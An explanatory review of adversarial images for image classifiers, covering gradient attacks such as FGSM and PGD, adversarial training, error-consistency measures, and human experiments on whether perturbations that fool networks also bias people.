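# Why no model yet matches people on adversarial images, and what human data are missing

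## What are adversarial images, and what would matching people mean?

An adversarial image is a picture built or altered by numerical optimisation so that a computer model's answer about it differs from a person's. The model is usually an image classifier, a program that gives a picture a label such as "panda" or "school bus". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using settings learned from labelled photographs. On standard collections of photographs, they do as well as people or better. Yet a change too slight for anyone to see can make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, and a network can label with high confidence a picture that looks to people like television static.

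People usually read adversarial images correctly, but not always, so a model matches people only if it gets the same images right and wrong as they do. As of December 2026, no published model is known to do this. In the newest test, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared people with 21 classifiers hardened against attack and found that the classifiers predicted a person's choices less well than other people's choices did.

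### How an attack works

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, often scaled to run from 0 to 1. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through layers of arithmetic that end in one score per class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. The training program calculates the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each of the network's internal weights changed slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

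An attacker uses the same method to change the picture instead of the network. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each of the 150,528 values, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. Shifting every value a little in the direction that raises the loss makes the network's answer worse.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in deep networks in a paper of 2014. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, recount, that team used a slow optimisation routine and found altered photographs that the eye could not tell from the originals but that networks misclassified. The same altered picture often misled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training data. Researchers call this carry-over transfer. Goodfellow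 and his co-authors then replaced the slow routine with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the loss. The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus sign of each value in it, so every pixel value changes by exactly ε.

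That ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Researchers usually apply it to each colour value in a pixel and write it as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 4. In the field's best-known example, a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change with an ε of 0.007, which on that network's number scale is the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Budgets in experiments with people can be much larger. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) used 32/255, and participants could see the changes on the screen.

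The one-step attack is crude but effective. Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε set to 0.25 to MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, and a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They state in a footnote that people read such digits without difficulty, but they report no experiment testing this.

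A single step relies on the slope at the original picture holding all the way to the edge of the budget, and in a deep network it often does not. A stronger attack takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The loss is now written L, α is the size of one step, and Π is a projection that moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether an attacker could do much better by starting from a different point. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses were nearly the same every time. They took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, but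 granted that there could be rare points with higher loss that gradients do not find.

A small change to an image can matter because its effects across many pixel values can add up. A simple linear classifier illustrates this, with numbers that describe no real network. It multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight has size 0.01, but some are positive and some negative. With a budget of 4/255, about 0.0157, an attacker who wants "cat" raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change adds only about 0.000157 to the score, but together they add about 23.6. If the changes had the same size but random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the expected shift would be zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If the score is the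 logarithm of the odds between the two labels, as in logistic regression, the attacker's change multiplies the odds of "cat" by roughly 18 billion, while a typical random change alters them by about 6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general formula: the shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear ones, but that claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found that a clean image and its attacked version do not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network's behaviour bends more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic shows how a very large number of tiny changes can add up, but it does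 not explain why deep networks in particular fail.

The standard defence, adversarial training, builds the attack into the training. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as a contest between two optimisations:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for instance every change of at most ε per pixel value, and E is the average over the training images. The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss on those worst cases. An early version in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which gave equal weight to clean and attacked digits, cut the deeper network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2%, as expected if the errors depend on the direction of the change.

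A network produced in this way, or by a similar defence, is called a robust model. Its robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The four robust models that Reznik and colleagues used to build their test images correctly classified 71.0% to 79.7% of clean photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Under AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, with a budget of 4/255, they correctly classified 42.2% to 62.3%. These figures cover only changes inside S. The training objective doesn't specify how a network should classify images changed by more than the budget or images that didn't start as photographs, and much of the evidence about people and models comes from such images.

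### The families of adversarial image

The panda is the product of a small-perturbation attack: the picture stays within the budget, a person notices nothing, and the label changes.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images without starting from a photograph. They searched for any image to which a network would give a chosen label with high confidence, either by following the gradient or by using an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly varies an image and keeps the versions that score best. The results are called fooling images, which are meaningless to people but which the network labels confidently. The network labelled one image of pure static "lion" with 99.99% confidence. Others, labelled "electric guitar" and "robin", resemble neither and are reprinted in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* by Dujmović, Malhotra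 and Bowers.

A less familiar family, label-keeping large perturbations, reverses the small-perturbation attack. Borji (2022), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, required the change to be larger than some threshold and the network to keep the correct label. The procedure is the gradient attack with the sign flipped, so each step lowers the loss for the true class while the image becomes harder to recognise. On MNIST, with changes so large that the digits were almost unrecognisable, a network kept the right label for about 75% of images after one step of optimisation and for more than 99% after five. Borji illustrates why keeping the correct label can count as a failure with a driver who sees a green light from far off and then loses sight of it in the rain. A person slows down, but a car whose classifier keeps returning "green" with full confidence, because somebody has manipulated the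 image, may drive through a light that has turned red.

Each of these attacks tests one model against a presumed correct answer. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) instead compares two models. The method starts with random noise and changes it until model A is confident that the image shows one class and model B is confident that it shows another. The simplest version maximises the smaller of two probabilities, the one A gives its class and the one B gives its class, so the score is high only when both are. One digit classifier labels one such image a 7, and the other labels it a 3. Since the two answers conflict, at least one model must be wrong, and nobody has to decide beforehand which. People's judgments of the image then count against one model or both. Images made from noise often look like nothing recognisable, so asking participants what they show is rather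 strange. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that an image generator trained on photographs can produce, and people largely agreed with one another about what those showed.

To make model metamers, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded the activity that a natural photograph produces at one stage of a network. They then altered an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage. This procedure doesn't use labels, but all later stages then match as well, so the network gives the altered image the photograph's label. If the network discards the same information as human vision, a person should recognise the object too. People largely could when the images were matched at early stages, but they were close to guessing when the match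 was at the latest stages.

Other attacks work on physical objects. Brown and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), optimised a printable sticker to work on average over many scenes, positions and viewing conditions. With the sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reproduces the attack with a banana, which people still recognise even though they can see the sticker. Athalye and colleagues used a similar averaging over viewpoints in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make the first 3D adversarial objects. The best-known is a 3D-printed toy turtle that a classifier labels as a rifle.

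Classifiers get some photographs wrong even though nobody has altered them. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019) collected such photographs in a test set called ImageNet-A. It holds 7,500 photographs that a standard classifier got wrong while giving the correct class less than 15% confidence, according to *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019). Cluttered or unusual backgrounds seem to be one cause. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained to locate objects did much better on these photographs than the classifiers they were built from. The best reached 53.95%, a high score at the time. The photographs are not strictly adversarial images, since nobody optimised them. But they were selected because a classifier failed on them, so they over-represent what that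 sort of classifier finds hard and are far from a fair sample of hard pictures.

### The two-sided standard

Judging whether a model errs on an adversarial image requires a definition of the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues object to defining adversarial images by their departure from human judgment, because by that definition nobody could ever make one that works on people. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label that people gave to the original, unaltered image. The two definitions almost always give the same result when the perturbation is small, but they can differ when it is large. Golan and colleagues point out that a large enough change may turn the image into a good example of another class, and a network that reports the new class, as people do, has then made no real error. A test of whether models match people must therefore compare the models' answers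 with the answers people give to the altered image.

A model therefore matches people only if it is right about the images they get right and makes the same errors they do on the rest.

A model can classify images accurately without matching people. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary test pictures, this network could score higher than one that relies on the animal's shape, even though it would be less humanlike.

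There is often no reason to want a model to make the same mistakes as people. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where we want the correct answer rather than a hurried person's answer. Similarly, if people misread an image because they saw it for only a fraction of a second, a classifier that reads it correctly has an advantage. But if the change to the image has destroyed the object, a person who errs or declines to answer is responding sensibly, because the evidence is no longer there. A model that keeps the original label with full confidence is relying on something that people do not use. In both cases, people's errors matter as much as their successes to a researcher who proposes a network as an account of human vision.

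The mismatch matters for safety because human overseers watch for the errors people make, and a system with different errors may fail in ways they neither expect nor notice. The mismatch also makes attacks harder to detect. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) describes attacks that alter features people use, such as an animal's face, as easier to spot than attacks that alter features people ignore.

A psychometric curve, a graph used in experimental psychology, can show both ways a network fails to match people. It plots an observer's accuracy against the strength of a stimulus, which here is the strength of the change to the picture. People's accuracy should start near 100%, stay there while the change is slight, and fall as the object disappears, until it reaches the level of guessing (one in sixteen, say, if the participant must choose among sixteen labels). Under a small-perturbation attack,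 an undefended network is too fragile, and its accuracy collapses at the far left of the curve, where people do not yet make errors. Under a label-keeping attack, a network is too stable, and its accuracy stays high at the far right, where people can only guess. The same network can fail in both ways because its curve depends on which change the attacker makes as well as on how large the change is. A defence that only improves accuracy on small changes therefore does not fix the second failure.

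Borji drew the curves this way in 2022, with hypothetical lines for both people and models. In the follow-up, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Borji acknowledged that nobody had measured the assumed gap for label-keeping perturbations. The human test in that paper had only five participants.

Even identical measured curves would not show that a network matches people, because each point on a curve is an average over many pictures. If a person and a network each misread 20 pictures out of 100 at some strength of change, they may have misread the same 20 or two entirely different sets. The curves also don't show what the wrong answers were. If a person mistakes a damaged picture of a cat for a dog and a network labels it a toaster, both answers count equally as errors.

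## How is agreement between people and models measured?

A model can be as accurate as people overall and still make entirely different errors. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, therefore treat predicting people's answers image by image as a much stricter test than matching their overall accuracy.

Counting the images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong also doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes, because two accurate observers agree on most images anyway. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two observers who each classify about 95% of images correctly. Even if they never misclassify the same image, they agree on about 90% of them.

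### Error consistency

Error consistency corrects for agreement of this kind. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure how far two raters agree. The calculation starts with how often two observers would agree if their errors had nothing to do with each other:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

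Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The first product is the chance that both observers are right and the second the chance that both are wrong. The score is then:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 images and both be wrong on about 4, so the expected agreement is 68%, which gives a score of 0. If they agree on 84 images, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they share 12 of the 20 errors each makes. The score is 1 if they misread exactly the same 20 images and −0.25 if they have no errors in common.

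A high score does not prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list into the same order by different steps. It is safer to infer a difference from a low score. If two observers' errors overlap no more than chance predicts, the observers are probably using different strategies.

Their main demonstration used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. These are not adversarial images, since nobody optimised them to mislead a model. Ten people classified them, and pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331. Average error consistency with people was only 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system, and 0.080 for AlexNet,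 a network from 2012. Yet CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other. The networks' errors were far from random, but they fell mostly on different pictures from the ones people found hard.

A gap in accuracy between people and a model limits how high their error consistency can be. In an experiment with black silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and networks 54%. A person and a network with those accuracies can agree on at most 79% of images, so their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.56. After a successful small-perturbation attack, the limit is far lower. If people classify 98 of 100 images correctly and the network 2, the highest possible score is below 0.001, and the score gives no information beyond the difference in accuracy. An informative test needs attacks of intermediate strength, at which both people and the model make some errors but neither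 is guessing.

Chance also affects the score considerably. With 160 images, the number in the silhouette experiment, two observers with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would score between about −0.15 and 0.15 in 95% of experiments. With 1,280 images, the range shrinks to about −0.05 to 0.05. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for measured scores and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another. AlexNet's lead of 0.014 over CORnet-S therefore deserves little weight.

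### Shared wrong labels

Error consistency counts two different wrong labels for the same image as a shared error. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measure called misclassification agreement. This is how often two observers gave the same wrong label to the images they both got wrong, corrected for chance as error consistency is.

In the example above, both observers mislabel the same 12 images. Suppose they give the same wrong label for six of them, and would match 10% of the time by chance, given how often each uses each label. Misclassification agreement is then (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44. The calculation ignores the other 88 images, so it is not very informative when errors are rare.

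The two measures can give quite different results for the same observers. Xu and colleagues applied both to answers from people and 31 models on distorted photographs. At very low contrast, people largely succeeded and failed on the same photographs, but they rarely chose the same wrong label. Pairs of people had similar error consistency under moderate blur and pixel noise, but noise led them to the same wrong label much more often. A distortion can evidently hide an object without suggesting anything else, or make it resemble something in particular. A model that matches people should reproduce this difference.

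### The human noise ceiling

People disagree with one another, so no model can predict every person's answer to every image. The human noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach given that disagreement. Researchers often estimate this ceiling as a range because they have a limited number of participants.

For the lower bound, researchers predict each participant's answers from those of all the other participants. For the upper bound, they use everyone's answers, including that participant's own. The upper bound is too generous because the prediction already contains part of the answer. The lower bound tends to be too strict because it leaves out the participant being predicted and so relies on a smaller sample.

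Suppose five of ten participants call a picture a cat and five call it a dog. Any single answer matches five people, so the upper bound is 50%. The lower bound comes from predicting each person's answer from the majority of the other nine. For each person who said "cat", the others favour "dog" by five to four, so the prediction is wrong. The same happens in reverse for everyone who said "dog", so the lower bound is zero. Real experiments average over many pictures, and the two bounds usually move closer together with more participants. If a model scores between them, the data are not enough to conclude that it falls short.

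Xu and colleagues use a simpler benchmark, the average agreement between pairs of people, which can be lower than the true ceiling. Suppose each person's result on an image, either right or wrong, differs from the group's usual result on a random fifth of images. Two people would then agree on 68% of images, but a model that always reproduced the usual result would agree with each person on 80%. A model can therefore beat this benchmark without being perfect, but one that falls well below it clearly does not match people.

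A model's raw score is hard to interpret without a benchmark such as the agreement between people. ResNet-50's 0.068 is about a fifth of the 0.331 that pairs of people reached on the same pictures. A score of 0.3 would look poor on a scale that ends at 1, but it would mean the model was almost as consistent with people as they were with one another. Xu and colleagues divide each model's score by the human score for the same type and strength of distortion. None of their 31 models came near human agreement overall, although several approached it on misclassification agreement when the distortion was mild.

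Dividing by human agreement stops working once people are guessing, because there is almost no agreement to divide by. Xu and colleagues exclude such images from their comparison of models. This is sensible for distortions, but for large perturbations that keep the model's label, it removes the images that would show the failure of interest, a model remaining confident when people can no longer recognize the object. Accuracy and confidence can capture this failure even if people's answers are random, but error consistency cannot.

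### What participants have to do

The same person can pass one test and fail another on the same picture, depending on which answers are allowed. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two labels and 6.25% with sixteen. The labels also determine which errors the test can detect. Someone who mistakes a wolf for a dog is still marked correct if the only choices are "dog" and "teapot". Free naming removes the hints that labels provide, but the experimenter must then decide whether "puppy" counts as "dog" and how to score a description such as "grey stripes".

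In the 2021 tests by Geirhos and colleagues, people chose among sixteen everyday categories, including dog, chair and airplane. The networks had learned 1,000 narrower classes, so the experimenters mapped their answers onto the same sixteen. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to limit the feedback processing the brain does after a first look. The short exposure and the noise made the comparison fairer to networks that pass information in only one direction. A model that matches people on this test therefore matches what they can do at a glance. People with unlimited time can inspect the details and change their minds.

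Comparing errors image by image also requires showing exactly the same images to several people. An earlier experiment had given different images to different participants, which was enough to measure average accuracy but not to compare errors this way, so Geirhos and colleagues had to collect new answers for the distortions it used.

A forced choice also doesn't distinguish a confident answer from a guess. Confidence ratings separate the two, and a participant who can rate every label can in effect reject them all by rating each one a poor fit. Another variation is to show several pictures and ask which one is the robin. The participant then only has to find the picture that looks most like a robin, whereas someone naming a single picture has to think of a robin without being prompted.

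### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that differences between human and machine behaviour often come from the test. The distinction in the title comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. English speakers stumble over long sentences because their memory is limited, even though they know the grammar. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface.

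To compare people and machines fairly, Firestone proposes putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Some perturbations are too small to change a single value on an ordinary 8-bit display, so they never reach a participant at a screen, and the participant's failure to respond is not evidence about how the mind processes them. Machines are limited too. A network that must pick one of its trained labels has no label for a picture that merely looks like a crossword puzzle. If a network labels a teapot with a dimpled surface a golf ball, a person who says "teapot" might well put "golf ball" second on a ranked list.

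The third approach changed the interpretation of an experiment with small crops of photographs. People's accuracy fell sharply once the crops shrank below a critical size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the experimenters had chosen those crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose crops by testing a network, the network's accuracy fell just as sharply.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and models. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone accepts this as a real gap in what those networks could do, because poor eyesight, an odd set of labels or pictures that favoured people could not explain it.

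Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, tested the argument on adversarial speech. Carlini and colleagues had removed features from recordings of voice commands that a speech-recognition program did not use. The program still recognised the commands, but nobody in a listening test could transcribe them. Lepori and Firestone argue that free transcription misses partial knowledge and so overstates the difference between people and machines. They made new recordings by the same method and ran five experiments, each with 100 people recruited online. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

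In the first experiment, participants heard a recording played forwards and backwards and chose the version that contained English. They were right 70.6% of the time, and 63.8% in a repeat of the experiment. In the second, they heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was speech, with 62.2% accuracy. The third used familiar phrases without their last word. For example, participants might choose between "milk" and "medicine" after "It is no use crying over spilled". They chose correctly 67.6% of the time.

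Seeing the word "milk" could help a listener make out the phrase, so the fourth experiment showed the two words only after the clip finished. Accuracy was 67.8% overall and 69.8% when participants played the clip just once. The last experiment used arithmetic problems such as "six minus two", and participants scored 64.6%. Someone who caught only the word "minus" might guess the smaller of the two answers, but participants scored 67.8% on the questions where that guess would have been wrong.

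These results are strong evidence that people heard more than noise, but much weaker evidence that they heard what the program recognized. If each listener either understood a clip or guessed, 67.6% correct corresponds to understanding about 35% of the clips. The third and fourth experiments also used only the 20 phrases that people had classified best in the second. The program was an older statistical system, not a deep neural network, and Lepori and Firestone argue that overlap with a system so unlike people makes the result more impressive. The overlap could just as well mean that scoring above chance on a two-choice test is weak evidence that two systems work alike.

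A lenient test can show agreement between people and models where there is none. Participants choosing between two labels will pick the model's label whenever it fits slightly better than the alternative, even if they think both are absurd. Lepori and Firestone ran their second experiment because people in the first might have picked the more speech-like clip without hearing either as speech. The same concern underlies the dispute between Dujmović and colleagues and Firestone's group over the answer options for fooling images.

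How lenient a test should be depends on its purpose. Offering labels and accepting second choices makes sense in a study of what information human vision can extract, but not in a study of whether a system's supervisor would notice an attack, because supervisors are not given two labels, one of them correct, to choose from. In either case, measuring how often people agree with one another on the same task provides a check. If people agree with a model on 75% of two-choice questions but with one another on 95%, a gap of 20 percentage points remains even though the easy format has raised both figures.

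## Do small perturbations that fool models affect people?

A person shown a slightly perturbed picture might notice the alteration, lean towards the attack's target label, or name the wrong object. None of these implies the others. Someone can see odd speckles on a photograph of a vase and still call it a vase, or lean slightly towards "cat" without noticing any speckles.

People notice perturbations once they are large enough, though how large depends on the attack. There is also good evidence that perturbations bias people's choices in the direction the attacker intended, but the bias is tiny compared with the effect on models. Evidence that people misname the object comes mostly from experiments in which they saw the image for less than a tenth of a second.

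### Noticing the change

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people recruited online to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person judged 50 images: ten original photographs and four attacked versions of each, with budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The attacks targeted ResNet50 or DenseNet121. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they noticed the change more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255.

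An attack with a budget of 1/255, which people almost never notice, made two networks misclassify nearly every picture. An undefended ResNet50's accuracy fell from 73.7% on clean bird photographs to 0.15% under attack, and DenseNet121's fell from 76.9% to 0.05%. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that small budgets are more dangerous than large ones wherever a human operator might spot an attack.

These participants had an easier task than a real operator would have. They had seen examples of clean and attacked pictures beforehand, 40 of their 50 images were attacked, and they could compare different versions of the same bird. Someone with no reason to suspect an attack would presumably notice less.

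The budget is also a poor guide to visibility, because it limits how much each pixel value changes but not the pattern the changes form. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Participants viewed 25 attacked and 25 clean images and flagged only 27.4% of the attacked ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255. In a second test, ten people had to pick the 20 most altered of 40 images, all attacked at 16/255. They picked 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from two others. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures only rank the attacks, but they show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in visibility.

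The format of the question can also affect the result. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs and asked which one was altered, with "both images are the same" as a third option. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the volunteers were right 35% of the time, which the paper treats as chance. But every pair contained an altered photograph, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so would always be marked wrong. The 35% could equally mean that people spotted the change in about a third of the pairs.

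### What people see in a glimpse

An attacker cannot compute the gradient of a brain, so Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations made to fool neural networks might also fool people. They attacked ten networks at once because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one the attacker has never seen. The ten networks covered six designs from 2015 and 2016 in the Inception and ResNet families. The attack averaged the networks' predictions and lowered the loss for the target class. For the main test, they kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

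They also added a layer that imitates the retina to the front of each network. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, so the layer blurred each part of the picture according to its distance from the centre. The amount of blur was based on measurements of the macaque visual system and the participant's 61-centimetre distance from the screen. This stopped the attack from relying on detail too fine for a participant's eye to resolve.

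Thirty-eight people took part. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns shown for 20 milliseconds each. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons. People make mistakes even on clean pictures when they see them so briefly, which makes a small extra effect easier to measure. The short exposure also limits feedback in the brain.

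The pictures came in four versions:

- the clean photograph;
- the photograph with a perturbation of 32/255 towards the other class, for instance a cat altered to make networks answer "dog";
- the photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down, so that the noise was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object;
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of 40/255 towards one of the two classes on offer.

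The aeroplane pictures provide the clearest evidence of bias. Neither button was correct, yet people chose the attacker's class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. If the perturbation had only made the pictures harder to see, they would have chosen both classes equally often. The bias was strongest for the spider and snake pair, and was significant only when people answered quickly.

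When the correct answer was available, people made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on those with the upside-down perturbation. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed these data and estimated that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower on the attacked pictures than on the upside-down controls in only 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one person tested on one pair of classes.

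Elsayed and colleagues tested the same pictures on two networks that they had not used to build the attack, an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained Inception network. Depending on the network and the pair of classes, accuracy was 85% to 95% with the perturbation upside down and 6% to 17% with it the right way up. Turning the perturbation the right way up lowered accuracy by 72 to 89 percentage points for these networks and by 4 to 9 points for people.

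Even the small human effect may arise partly because the perturbations hide the animal, rather than because people see the attacker's class. A perturbation the right way up can hide the animal's edges, while an upside-down one falls elsewhere. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this by giving 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog pictures. The participants still made more errors on the attacked pictures, 13.5% against 8.9%, and the researchers accept that hidden features could explain part of the original result. The follow-up also weakens the 2018 claim that the perturbations do not fool people who have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues based that claim largely on inspecting the pictures themselves, and also on an email survey in which 13 people looked at one spider image.

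### What people choose with unlimited time

A budget of 32/255 is much larger than most attacks on networks use. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore designed a more sensitive test, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255 and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph (for example, of an omelette) side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since the versions differed only in their perturbations, only the perturbations could lead participants to favour one.

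The researchers built the perturbations by attacking six networks trained on ImageNet. At each step they rotated, resized and shifted the picture at random, so the result would not depend on a particular screen or viewing angle. They then ran three experiments, each with almost 400 people recruited online.

| The two versions of the photograph | Share choosing the predicted version (95% confidence interval) |
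|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 53–55% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | 55–57% |
| Another object altered towards "cat", and the same object altered towards "truck" | 55–57% |

"Cat" and "truck" are examples; each experiment used four classes or pairs of classes, and the bias appeared for all of them. The bias grew with the perturbation budget but was still reliable at 2/255 in all three experiments.

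Each experiment makes up for a weakness in another. An attack could make a cat look more cat-like by sharpening the photograph, which would produce the first result even if people and models recognise cats by different features. The second experiment's mirrored perturbation matches the attack in strength and statistics, but people might pick whichever version looks more distorted. The attacked versions did look more distorted, though a control experiment indicated that participants weren't choosing on that basis. The third experiment deals with this problem best, because participants saw the same pair of images and were asked sometimes which was more cat-like and sometimes which was more truck-like. A preference for sharper or noisier pictures would favour the same version each time, but people's choices changed with the question.

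In further checks, the researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect, or that it was stronger where the perturbation was more noticeable. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the data.

The effect is nevertheless very small. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, participants in the third experiment chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the network's bias was about 18 times as large. Each participant judged 96 pairs, not counting attention checks. If these were split equally among the four budgets, each participant saw 24 pairs at 2/255, and the average person would choose the predicted version in about 12.5 of them rather than 12. A bias this small can't be detected in one person with so few pairs, so the experiment needed hundreds of participants.

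Inattention cannot explain the difference between people and the network, although it does pull people's choices towards 50%. If people were as biased as the network, they would score 52% only if they paid attention on fewer than 6% of trials, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed the attention checks.

*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that the perturbations biased participants' choices, although participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily and didn't feel that they were seeing cats. They still saw the original object. When they had to classify single attacked pictures, they made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16/255.

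*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) contrasts two findings that appear to conflict. Veerabadran and colleagues found that perturbations bias people's choices, while another group found that perturbations made on standard networks fail to change what people perceive. Both can be true if the perturbations are strong enough to tip a choice between two nearly identical pictures but too weak to change how someone names one of them.

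### Does the type of network matter?

Veerabadran and colleagues also asked whether some networks produce perturbations that affect people more. They compared convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, with self-attention networks, which cut the picture into patches and process each patch using information from all the others. Convolutional networks are partly inspired by the visual system, while self-attention was first developed for language. The study used two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ResNet-200, and two self-attention networks, both vision transformers. The two pairs had the same training data and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%.

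Perturbations from both kinds of model biased people in the cat-or-truck kind of test. People chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time for convolution and 52.5% for self-attention, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a direct comparison at 16/255, 396 people saw one perturbation of each kind, both aimed at the same class, and chose the picture that looked more like that class. They preferred the self-attention version in about 60% to 63% of trials.

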